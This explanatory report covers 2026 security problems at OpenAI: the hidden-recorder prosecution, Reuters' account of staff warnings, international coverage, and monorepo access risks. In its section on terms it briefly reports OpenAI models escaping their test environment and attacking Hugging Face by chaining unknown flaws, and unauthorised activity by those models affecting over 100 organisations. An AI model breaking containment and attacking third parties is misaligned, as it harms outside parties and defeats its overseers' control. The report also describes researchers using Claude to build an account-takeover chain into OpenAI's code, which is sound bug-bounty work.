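# Reaction to the November 2026 reports of security lapses at OpenAI

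## The hidden recorder and the Reuters report

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is one of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In the autumn of 2026, two disclosures drew attention to its security. On 13 October, the US government announced a criminal charge against an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. On 3 November, the news agency Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's secrets. Many of the journalists, security specialists and politicians who reacted to the disclosures said or implied that OpenAI had neglected protection against spying for foreign governments or competitors in order to keep up in the AI race.

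The two disclosures are different kinds of evidence for that charge. The recorder case is a prosecution of one man, with dates, video footage and a defendant who can respond. The Reuters report covers a company's practices over at least four years, and most of it comes from unnamed sources. Prosecutors could be right about Alfozan even if the critics are wrong about OpenAI, and vice versa.

### The recorder case

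Nearly all the public detail comes from investigators and prosecutors. The US Department of Justice's press release of 13 October, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), outlines the case, and prosecutors have added to it in later filings. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

*OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, gives a fuller account of the criminal complaint. Prosecutors allege that between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan asked a workplace "productivity tool" about building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacity, calendars, and where the leadership and outside partners usually met. Then, from 24 to 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife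 to ask for help with building a recorder, disguising it, testing it and reaching it remotely. Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that the FBI believes this was Alfozan. Investigators cite several identifiers that the account shared with his own, but the defence can contest that inference. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI* that the government's release did not mention any charge against the wife.

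OpenAI says the recorder was installed around 28 September. On 30 September, its staff found the device in a USB port on the back of the conference room's television. Whoever put it there had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. According to the complaint, executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, commercial deals and relations with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, but security cameras had filmed him nearby on several dates.

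The dates of some of the chatbot queries deserve more attention than they got. Investigators date queries about the recorder, including its MAC address (a number that identifies one piece of network hardware), to 27 and 28 September, but OpenAI did not find the recorder until the 30th. If those dates are right, the person typing the queries knew about the device before the company did.

By 5 October a hidden camera was filming the room. Prosecutors allege that it recorded Alfozan entering and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in a different room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second recorder much like the first. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and he first appeared in court on 13 October, when the complaint became public. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had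 improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

On Sunday 18 October, prosecutors alleged for the first time that a foreign state was involved, in a memo asking the court to hold Alfozan until trial. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) covers the main allegations. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan was in frequent contact over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family through 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, the day of the hidden-camera footage. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and wanted him to join it. One message in May 2026 read "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan answered "100". Asked repeatedly when he would leave OpenAI, he replied that he would stay until his stock vested.

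Alfozan had also booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. According to prosecutors, cited in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), his wife and infant son left without him after the arrest, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. The government used all this to argue that Alfozan was a flight risk with Saudi backing. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) led with that point in its 19 October coverage.

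The flight, the recruitment and a note called "Riyadh tasks" (find an apartment, find a job for his wife, get a Saudi passport for his son), all cited in the memo, fit a man about to move home and take a better job. They support the claim that he might flee more than the claim that he spied. Messages recruiting an engineer don't show that anyone asked him for a recording. The military official's tickets are harder to explain as part of a job move, though they came after the arrest and could be a government helping a citizen's stranded family.

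The allegation hardest to explain innocently came from another passage in the court papers, which Reuters described in November. Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to look for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and to find out which company officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. An engineer might ask that out of curiosity about his home country, but that explanation is harder to accept if he was also carrying a spare recorder.

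On November 24, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported prosecutors' further claims that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. These claims make OpenAI's October statement less reassuring, but they do not strictly contradict it, because a confidential document need not be source code, customer data or model weights. A day later, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported Alfozan's release and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. The court accepted conditions for his freedom before trial, despite prosecutors' warnings in October about flight and national security, but did not rule on his guilt.

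### What the charge covers

The October charge is much narrower than the talk of spying around it. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of "using or endeavoring to use a device to intercept oral communications", an offence under section 2511(1)(b) of the federal criminal code. Because the charge includes "endeavoring", the government need not show that the recorder caught a conversation or that anyone listened to one. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of $250,000 and three years of supervised release.

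Economic espionage is a separate crime, under section 1831 of the same code, with a maximum of 15 years. There the government has to prove that the defendant took a trade secret, or tried to, and that he intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Ordinary theft of trade secrets sits in between: it needs the secret but not the foreign state. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of that kind against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom it accused of taking AI technology while secretly working for two Chinese companies. (Prosecutors added economic espionage counts against Ding later.)

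The charge against Alfozan does not require prosecutors to prove that a trade secret or a foreign beneficiary was involved. A conviction would therefore establish that he bugged the room, or tried to, but not for whom or why. Prosecutors have said he could face "additional serious charges", and the contacts with the Saudi royal would matter far more to those than to the charge in the complaint. US law presumes Alfozan innocent unless a court convicts him. His lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC in October that the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him" and asked the public to withhold judgement.

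### The Reuters report

Reuters published *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) on Tuesday 3 November, and other outlets reprinted it over the following day. The article begins by reporting that a number of former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed the recorder. It then moves from Alfozan to a longer account of warnings inside the company, which began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and which staff took to top leaders and the board of directors.

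The five insiders did not confirm everything in the Reuters report, though readers could easily think they had. AsiaOne's reprint, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), helps separate the claims they confirmed from the rest. One further claim, about security reviews, comes secondhand from Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary on a technology news site.

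| Who stands behind it | What Reuters reported |
|---|---|
| Five unnamed people | Staff warned leaders and the board that controls were lax; some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals; a single code repository exposed the details of many projects to anyone with access to the code |
| Three unnamed people | Researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through a regular security review |
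| Two unnamed people | OpenAI has begun to change course, and the executive Thibault Sottiaux now runs an internal security initiative |
| One unnamed person | In August Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure |
| One unnamed person, and OpenAI | The company has restricted access to sensitive work |
| Will DePue, a former researcher, in a post on X | AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" |
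| Justice Department and court papers | Alfozan's arrest and his alleged searches |
| Elana Widmann, OpenAI spokesperson | The company invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states |

Reuters had five sources, a respectable number for a story of this kind, but they vouched only for what employees had argued and concluded, not for whether the employees were right. They said employees had raised concerns and argued that foreign governments could have obtained secrets easily. They also said some staff had concluded from meetings with management that it put competition first. Reuters described the five only as familiar with the matter or with OpenAI's practices, so a reader cannot tell how many of them worked on security, how many have left, or whether several were recounting the same few conversations.

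DePue is the only named critic. In his quoted remarks, he makes a general claim about the leaders of AI companies and describes no particular lapse. He resigned in April 2026, before the engineers reportedly changed jobs in August.

Some of the unnamed people's claims are concrete enough for OpenAI to deny, and it did not deny all of them. The company did not dispute that it has a monorepo (a single code repository that holds most of a company's projects), only how much of the important material is in it. Its response therefore partly confirms the facts they described.

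OpenAI rejects the general picture. Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and said its recent actions were evidence of a security programme "doing its job". The day before the article came out, OpenAI announced a round of security work with outside researchers from Cathedral Systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, so the order of the two dates is weak evidence of which prompted the other.

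Nothing in the unnamed people's accounts to Reuters shows that anyone outside OpenAI obtained secrets through the gaps they described, and nobody has shown that those gaps made the recorder possible. Radar Digital made both points on 4 November. A tighter code repository would not have stopped someone from plugging a device into a television. The second point is easy to miss because the article begins with the recorder, and readers naturally take what follows as its explanation.

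People confuse the Reuters report with an earlier story that has a nearly interchangeable headline. On 29 September, before anyone had found the recorder, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed warnings to top executives months before some of OpenAI's AI systems got out of their tests. Those warnings concerned the security of models under test, while Reuters wrote mainly about people gaining access to the company's secrets.

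### The terms

"Security" covers all of this in ordinary speech, and a fair part of the confusion in the coverage comes from that.

*Operational security* means the everyday practices that keep an organisation's sensitive information from unauthorised people. One example is a rule about which employees may look up where and when the executives meet, which matters here because of what Alfozan allegedly asked the company's own tools. Security engineers often start from *least privilege*, the rule that each person or program may reach only what its task requires. A billing engineer who can read the code of an unreleased model has more access than least privilege allows.

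An *insider threat* is the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses it. The standard Silicon Valley example also involves Saudi Arabia. In the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, prosecutors accused Twitter staff of using their access to look up users' private information and passing it to Saudi officials. The charge was acting as illegal agents of a foreign government, a different offence from the one Alfozan faces.

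*Model weights* are the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves. A thief who took the weights of OpenAI's best model could run a copy without paying to train it. *Research secrets* are the methods, code and experimental results that would help a rival build a comparable model. The rival would still have to build it, but might avoid years of failed attempts. A microphone behind a television can pick up research secrets if executives discuss them, but not weights, which are very large files of numbers.

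A *weakness* is a gap that someone could use, a *breach* is the actual use of that gap, and a *theft* is the taking of information as a result. In July 2024, for example, an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations as unencrypted text. This was a weakness, and OpenAI patched it. Fortune (2024) also described a more serious incident that the New York Times had just uncovered, in which a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system (a breach) and took details of the company's technology (a theft). OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but had not told the public. Almost everything in the 2026 Reuters report is about weaknesses. The recorder was a breach if the prosecutors are right, and what it captured is not public.

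Finally, espionage differs from a *containment failure*, in which an AI system gets out of its test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside a test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the system had worked alone over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown software flaws. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. In those incidents OpenAI's software harmed others, and no spy took anything from OpenAI. The same sloppy habits could in principle cause both problems, but the Hugging Face attack does not by itself prove that spies could steal from OpenAI.

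### Events from July 2026

- July: OpenAI models under test attack Hugging Face.
- August: Sottiaux moves a quarter of the production engineers to security work, according to one unnamed person.
- About 28 September: someone installs the recorder.
- 29 September: The New York Times reports two employees' warnings about model testing.
- 30 September: OpenAI staff find the recorder.
- 4 October: Ruberry reports OpenAI's alerts to more than 100 organisations about its models' activity.
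- 5 October: a hidden camera films Alfozan in the conference room, and security staff find a second recorder in his bag.
- 9 October: federal agents arrest Alfozan.
- 13 October: the Justice Department announces the charge.
- 14 October: the Federal Trade Commission demands documents on AI safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relayed.
- 18 October: prosecutors allege the Saudi contacts in their detention memo.
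- 2 November: OpenAI announces the security work with Cathedral Systems.
- 3 November: Reuters publishes its report on years of staff warnings.
- 24 November: Moon reports the allegations about Dropbox and photographed files.
- 24 November: Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports on recruitment by OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 25 November: Combs reports Alfozan's release on bond.

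## How news outlets in different countries told the story

In the days after Reuters published its report on 3 November, news sites in Asia, Europe and Latin America ran their own versions. They worked from the Reuters text, which cited five unnamed sources and included a denial from OpenAI. Hardly any of them had new facts to add, so the differences between versions usually came from editors or translators.

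Some of these articles reprint Reuters' text under a local headline. Others are rewrites, in which a journalist retells the report and chooses what to put first. None of the reprints or rewrites includes independent reporting on the staff warnings, meaning reporting based on the newsroom's own sources or documents. They are good evidence of how editors framed the story, but not of the state of OpenAI's security.

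### The reprints

Singapore's AsiaOne ran the article on 4 November under the headline "OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say". India's Deccan Chronicle ran it the same day under a Reuters byline, with the same headline but without "sources say".

The missing words, "sources say", matter less than they seem to. They show how Reuters knows that employees complained, but both headlines still imply that the lapses were real, because that is what "warned about lapses" means in ordinary English. "Alleged lapses" would have left the question open. The reader has to go into the text to learn that the evidence is what five people told a reporter, which appears in the second sentence of both reprints.

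AsiaOne's choice of picture probably shaped the story more than those two words did. It put a surveillance still of a man prosecutors identify as Alfozan above an article mostly about who could read OpenAI's code, which makes it even easier to assume that the first explains the second.

### Four claims in the 3DNews headline

3DNews, a Russian technology site, used the strongest wording. It said in its headline that OpenAI had neglected protection against espionage for years for the sake of the AI race, and that its developments were now under threat. Reuters' text supports some of these claims much better than others.

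Reuters reported that staff had been warning about security "for years", with the warnings going back about four years. 3DNews instead reported that OpenAI had neglected security for years. Staff could complain for four years whether a company did nothing, fixed only some problems, or fixed them too slowly for the people who have to worry about them. Reuters' sources don't establish which of these was true of OpenAI.

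Two phrases in the Reuters text come close to describing neglect. Employees argued that controls were "so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information" with little trouble. Reuters also asked OpenAI to comment on the employees' "view that management did not act on these issues". Both are the employees' opinions, and OpenAI disputes them.

3DNews also narrowed the complaint to spying in its headline. Reuters' sources spoke of security in general and named foreign governments as one of several groups of outsiders. An engineer who thinks too many people can read the code has reason to worry about criminals and competitors as well as spies.

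3DNews' headline is furthest from its source on the question of motive. Reuters reported that "some staffers" came out of conversations with leaders and the board "concluding that management was more focused on keeping pace with competitors" than on security. Five people told Reuters about that conclusion. The headline repeats it but leaves out the staffers, the five people and Reuters.

The meaning also changed. A company can focus more on its rivals than on security and still spend heavily on security. Saying that it neglected security for the sake of competing is a stronger accusation, which needs evidence that the company chose to give up one for the other.

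Like Reuters, 3DNews presents the motive in its summary as something some employees had concluded, but the 3DNews headline leaves out that attribution. The headline could have cited Will DePue, whose post asserts the motive outright, though only about AI leaders in general.

3DNews' headline has more support for its claim of present danger than for its claim about motive. Reuters noted that OpenAI's main code repository was dense and complicated, which may once have put off attackers, but added a worrying point about the present: "Now, AI agents can sift through that amount of material." The same article also reports that OpenAI recently tightened its security, and that the company says much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories. Much of the criticism is in the past tense, including the part about research documents on GitHub and Slack. The full article leaves it unclear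 how exposed OpenAI is today, and 3DNews' headline doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

Limited space is a weak defence of 3DNews' headline, because an attribution such as "some staff concluded" takes very little room, as a Bangladeshi version shows. On 5 November, bdnews24.com published *নিরাপত্তা দুর্বলতা নিয়ে আগেই সতর্ক করেছিলেন ওপেনএআই কর্মীরা* (2026), a mild headline that means roughly "OpenAI employees had already warned about security weaknesses". In the line below it, bdnews24.com makes two of 3DNews' claims, about motive and present danger: in trying to keep up with rivals, OpenAI is putting its technology and important information at risk. The line ends with three words in Bangla that mean "former employees say", so readers get the accusation at nearly full strength and know who made it.

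### How other rewrites drifted

bdnews24.com has a problem of its own, in the sourcing. Reuters called its five sources people familiar with the matter, or with OpenAI's practices. The Bangla text describes them as five former and current people connected with it, which sounds like a mix of past and present employees. That may well be true, but Reuters did not say so. A translator looking for a natural phrase could easily make the change without noticing, and the result is a set of witnesses who seem closer to the events than Reuters had established.

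In France, the technology site Clubic covered the story on the evening of 4 November. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : des employés alertaient depuis des années sur de graves failles*, writes that employees had been warning for years of "serious" internal flaws, a stronger word than anything in Reuters' headline. The article's short description is more careful in its grammar. French journalists use the conditional for information they are passing on without vouching for it, and the description says that there *would be* a real security problem at OpenAI and that it *would have been* dragging on for many years. The nearest English equivalent is "reportedly", and a machine translation that misses the convention would either read oddly or lose the hedge.

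In its teaser for sharing the article, Clubic went further than Reuters, writing, again in the conditional, that internal warnings had gone unanswered for years. Reuters reported that employees thought management had failed to act, which could mean that management answered but the employees found the answer inadequate.

Olhar Digital, a Brazilian technology site, gave the same article two titles with quite different emphases. Antonelli (2026), in *Funcionários da OpenAI alertaram por anos sobre falhas de segurança*, has a headline close to Reuters' own: OpenAI employees warned for years about security flaws in the company's systems. The page title used by browser tabs and search engines translates as "OpenAI strengthens security after years of warnings about flaws". The headline focuses on ignored employees, while the page title focuses on the company fixing the problem, and which one readers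 saw first depended on how they reached the page.

Antonelli's article also makes the boldest factual claim of the group. According to the page's description, which search engines and social networks often show under a link, the warnings revealed gaps that "exposed code and meetings". The claim about code is defensible if it means exposed to OpenAI's own staff. The mention of meetings can only refer to the recorder, and it presents the recorder as a result of the weaknesses that employees had complained about, a link that Reuters did not assert.

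The line under Antonelli's headline refers to "improper access and break-ins" at Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. This wider scope is more useful than that of most coverage for judging whether OpenAI was unusually careless, since a problem common to all frontier labs is weaker evidence against any one of them.

### Two cautious versions

Radar Digital, which publishes in Portuguese, Spanish and English, was the most careful not to go beyond the evidence. Its English headline on 4 November was "OpenAI received internal security alerts since before ChatGPT, Reuters reveals". The article cautions that the accounts prove neither a leak nor a link to the recorder. It ends by saying that the testimony cannot establish how extensive any weakness is now, or that all the old warnings went unanswered, a point that applies directly to the coverage by 3DNews and Clubic.

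Even so, Radar Digital's version has slips. It uses "reveals", which implies established fact, although Reuters was reporting testimony. It says some employees believed that management put speed and competition first "at the expense of security", which is closer to the trade-off 3DNews described than to the comparison Reuters made. The English edition also misquotes OpenAI's Elana Widmann. She told Reuters that protecting the company's technology, data and people "is a responsibility we take seriously". Radar Digital's quotation begins "We take seriously the responsibility to protect", presumably because someone translated her words into Portuguese and then back, though the meaning is the same.

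Radar Digital's article mentions foreign governments only once, in OpenAI's list of the threats it defends against. It omits the employees' fear that such governments could get hold of the company's secrets, so a reader would not learn that some staff thought OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign states.

Late on 3 November, EconoTimes published "OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings", which opens with OpenAI's announcement from the day before and puts the staff warnings second. The article doesn't mention spying or foreign governments. It quotes Widmann's sentence about responsibility but leaves out the end, where she called the matter "of national importance", the only hint of geopolitics in the quotation.

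The word "earlier" in that headline also makes the complaints sound confined to the past. Reuters described complaints that began before ChatGPT and went on for years. EconoTimes wrote that employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched, and did not mention that the complaints continued. Reuters dates only the first internal concerns to that period and gives no date for the conversations with the board. Leaving out the later complaints makes OpenAI look a good deal better, as if it heard some complaints in 2022 and is running security sprints in 2026.

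EconoTimes also made it less clear who said what. Reuters cited three people as saying that testing tools lacked regular security reviews, but EconoTimes credited this to "the sources", which readers will take to mean all five. EconoTimes also credited the sources with the idea that extra security could complicate the stock market listings planned by OpenAI and Anthropic, which was Reuters' own observation.

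EconoTimes did more than repeat OpenAI's publicity. It pointed out that OpenAI had promised larger rewards to people who report critical flaws but had not given the amounts or a starting date, or said when the new sprint would begin. A business site has reason to treat an announcement as the news and old complaints as the background. Still, it is remarkable that readers of EconoTimes and 3DNews might not have recognised the two articles as the same story, since both articles relied on the same Reuters report.

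### Do the differences follow national lines?

The table compares the eight versions. "At the top" means in the headline or the short summary that goes with it, which is often all a reader sees in a search result or news feed.

| Outlet | Country | Headline in English | Is espionage named? | Is the motive attributed? | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaOne | Singapore | OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say | As foreign governments, in the text | Yes, to some staff | In the text |
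| Deccan Chronicle | India | OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years | As foreign governments, in the text | Yes, to some staff | Not at the top |
| 3DNews | Russia | OpenAI neglected protection against espionage for years for the sake of the AI race; its developments are now under threat (paraphrase) | Yes, in the headline | In the summary only | Not in the headline |
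| Olhar Digital | Brazil | OpenAI employees warned for years about security flaws in the company's systems | Not at the top | No motive at the top | Not at the top |
| Clubic | France | OpenAI: employees had been warning for years of serious internal security flaws | Not at the top | No motive at the top | Not at the top |
| bdnews24.com | Bangladesh | OpenAI employees had already warned about security weaknesses | As foreign governments, in the text | Yes, to former employees | Not at the top |
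| Radar Digital | Not stated | OpenAI received internal security alerts since before ChatGPT, Reuters reveals | Only as a threat OpenAI defends against | Yes, to some employees | At the top and in the text |
| EconoTimes | Not stated | OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings | No | No motive given | In the text, after the company's sprint |

Eight articles are too few to show a national pattern, and even eighty would not be enough if each country still had only one or two. The only headline that mentioned espionage came from Russia, where an editor might enjoy a story about a careless American company. But one of the eight headlines had to be the strongest, and if it had been the Brazilian one, an explanation involving Brazil would have been just as easy to think of.

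With only one article per country, we also can't separate a country's influence from that of a particular site or editor. 3DNews, Clubic and Olhar Digital all cover technology and compete for clicks, and that commercial pressure explains a dramatic headline at least as well as nationality does. The framing also varies within single articles: 3DNews' headline doesn't match its own summary, and Olhar Digital's two titles are nearly opposite in meaning. If one newsroom's framing can vary that much in one article, the differences between countries in the table are about what one would expect from chance and habit.

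A fair test would need many outlets from each country, including both general newspapers and technology sites, and readers who score the headlines without knowing where they came from. It would also need coverage in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and German, which the table lacks. The lack of Arabic is the most frustrating, because Reuters mentioned a Saudi royal's attempts to recruit Alfozan, and Arabic coverage could show how editors in the Gulf handled that.

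The best example of Chinese coverage of OpenAI's security that autumn concerns a different report, a New York Times article of 29 September that people confuse with the Reuters report. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) retold the Times article on 30 September in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), whose title means "US media: OpenAI had received staff warnings before its AI went out of control, but senior leaders chose to ignore them". The headline attributes the story to American media but also changes "ignored" to "chose to ignore".

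### Many articles, one report

The number of sites that carried the Reuters story adds nothing to the evidence for it. A reader who searched for the story on 5 November would have found it on many sites, in several languages, and might reasonably have felt that it was well established. But neither AsiaOne nor 3DNews was in a position to check it. If Reuters' five sources had been wrong about OpenAI, AsiaOne would still have printed the article and 3DNews would still have written its headline. At most, the repetition shows that editors around the world trust Reuters, which they already had good reason to do.

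Reuters relied on a single unnamed person for the claim that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. A rewrite in EconoTimes gave the claim some support. Drawing on OpenAI's announcement of 2 November, it reported that 25% of the company's *product* engineers took part in the previous security sprint. The two descriptions do not match exactly, since taking part in a sprint is less than a change of job. But the fraction is the same, and because the second figure comes from OpenAI, it is better evidence on this point than all the reprints of the Reuters story.

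The strongest independent reporting came before Reuters' report. For its article of 29 September, The New York Times saw emails in which the two employees complained of poor monitoring during tests. According to Phoenix's account of the article, executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra safeguards followed. The emails document one instance of the attitude that Reuters' sources described in general terms. But they concern containment, so they don't show that executives were also lax about spies.

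Another part of the same article is closer to Reuters' subject. Independent security researchers told the Times that they had found flaws which let them see OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others which exposed internal code and users' ChatGPT conversations. They said that OpenAI at first dismissed their reports. These researchers were outsiders describing what they had accessed themselves, so their account does not depend on staff opinion. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, made roughly the accusation in 3DNews' headline under his own name, five weeks before that headline appeared. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language account, he thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a lab that had grown startlingly fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. Saxe's view is an outside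 expert's inference, and he did not mention espionage.

Older reporting supports the claim about duration. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*, which only summarizes the Times' 2024 report on the hacking of OpenAI's internal messaging system, mentions employees who feared that if a private individual could break in, foreign adversaries could too. The Times had therefore found the same worry among OpenAI's staff more than two years before Reuters did. However, the two outlets' accounts may not be independent, because a former employee who spoke to the Times in 2024 could also have spoken to Reuters in 2026. Readers cannot rule this out, since both outlets protected their sources.

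Some of the separate reporting is more favourable to OpenAI. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a brief from 2025, describes an overhaul of OpenAI's security to protect its intellectual property from corporate espionage, with stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The effort had been under way since 2024, and OpenAI sped it up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The evidence is comparable to Reuters', since it comes from several unnamed people close to the company, and such people often want the company to look good. But anyone who believes the five unnamed people in the 2026 reporting would need a reason to dismiss these earlier sources.

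The two accounts can both be true if OpenAI did clamp down but not far enough, which would also explain why Reuters' sources described it as only beginning to change its strategy in 2026. But if "neglected for years" means that OpenAI did nothing about spies, the accounts contradict each other.

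## Whether the reported weaknesses exposed OpenAI to foreign spies

Critics who accuse OpenAI of neglecting espionage assume that its secrets were easy to take. Reuters' sources gave three reasons to think so: anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects, research documentation was kept on GitHub and Slack, and researchers changed the tools for testing models without regular security reviews. The evidence is strongest for the monorepo, the shared repository that holds the company's code, because three outsiders got into it in July 2026.

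### Who could read the monorepo

Companies use monorepos because new features tend to require changes in many parts of the code. Mishra (2026) explains in *Reducing our monorepo size to improve developer velocity* that an AI feature at the file-storage company Dropbox often needs small changes to ranking, retrieval, evaluation and the user interface. An engineer who can see all of that code can make the changes without asking four teams for access.

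On 2 November, the day before the Reuters report, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the size of its monorepo and the demands on it had grown "at a staggering pace" over the past year. The company built a new storage system, Pando, to keep up. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, Pando now serves all development in the monorepo and sends out nearly a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data a day.

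That volume could make a theft harder to detect. Nesbitt mentions that at Databricks, a data company, the history of the monorepo's main branch takes up 20 to 50 gigabytes. If OpenAI's took up 50, a petabyte would equal 20,000 full copies every day. One more copy would not stand out by its size, so OpenAI would have to notice who took it or where it went.

Pando works with Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, and Git has no good way to hide one folder from someone who may read the rest. GitHub, where OpenAI's engineers have worked on their code, has the same limit. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub lets a company restrict an account to selected repositories, or let it read without writing, but that these permissions apply to a whole repository. If a company keeps nearly everything in one repository, it can't give an employee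 access to only part of that repository.

GitHub has finer controls over changes, such as letting a company require the owners of a piece of code to approve any edit before it takes effect. This protects well against sabotage but doesn't stop spying, because a spy mostly wants to read the code.

A company can have a monorepo without opening all of it to every engineer. Nesbitt cites a Databricks engineer who says that Scion, the system Anthropic built for its own code, has a separate access list for each folder, as do older systems such as Perforce and Google's Piper. Anthropic (2026) says it moved to Scion in five months, in a year when the changes it merged rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September. So a direct competitor adopted software that can limit access by folder while growing very fast, though this doesn't show how strictly Anthropic sets those limits.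 Nesbitt doesn't mention similar limits in Pando, but his summary is mostly about speed and could easily have left them out.

### Three outsiders get in

The best evidence on how easily an outsider could reach OpenAI's code was public nearly seven weeks before the Reuters report. Researchers at the security startup Hacktron were looking for flaws under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report them. They began on 23 July with a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-in system, let them take over the accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code. Plumb reports that the researchers reached the monorepo less than 72 hours after their first discovery.

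The Hacktron team used Anthropic's Claude models to write the attack. An older model failed to produce a reliable version, but Anthropic released a newer model that night, and it succeeded the next day. Hacktron's chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, said in effect that they were just three ordinary people with AI subscriptions, according to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (roughly, "Three people plus Claude break into OpenAI's core code base! AI is lowering the bar for hackers"), a Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal report of 17 September. This slightly understated their advantage, since the team had access to a version of Claude reserved for qualified security professionals. But the same article cites a finding by the security company ThreatDown that criminals sell similar access for as little as $800.

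The two accounts differ on what the researchers saw. Plumb writes that they stopped before reading OpenAI's source code. 张 writes that they read files in the monorepo through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised they might be accessing sensitive data. Both could be right if the files were documentation. As proof of access, the team had proposed adding its name to a documentation file, but OpenAI did not accept the change. OpenAI said its review of GitHub found only "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes.

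OpenAI responded quickly, confirming its fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report, and paid the team $6,500. The fix closed that route but does not rule out that an attacker had already used it.

This episode is better evidence for what Reuters' sources said about ease of access than anything they offered themselves. However, Hacktron got in through the forum and the sign-in system, and the monorepo affected only how much it could reach afterwards. If OpenAI had divided its code into dozens of repositories by team, the same stolen account would have opened only the ones that employee used.

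The attack also shows why the excessive staff access that Reuters' sources complained about is a problem even if every employee is honest. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access.

### What a spy would find there

OpenAI's main defence, which it gave to Reuters, is that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code, critical details of its models, or their weights.

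Separate repositories are the right remedy in principle. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that two pieces of code with different security needs may not belong in the same monorepo. But "much" of the most sensitive work does not mean all of it, and outsiders cannot check what OpenAI moved or when.

Some of the testimony also conflicts. People familiar with the monorepo, cited in 张's article, agreed with the company that it holds no model weights, but said it holds core algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient.

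The disagreement may be over what "critical" means. If OpenAI had a method that cut the cost of training by a fifth, it could leave the method in the monorepo and still describe the monorepo's contents accurately, because the method isn't a detail of any particular model. A competitor would still want it badly. Unless OpenAI says more about which methods the monorepo contains, its reply is convincing about weights but only partly convincing about research secrets.

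### How AI agents change the risk

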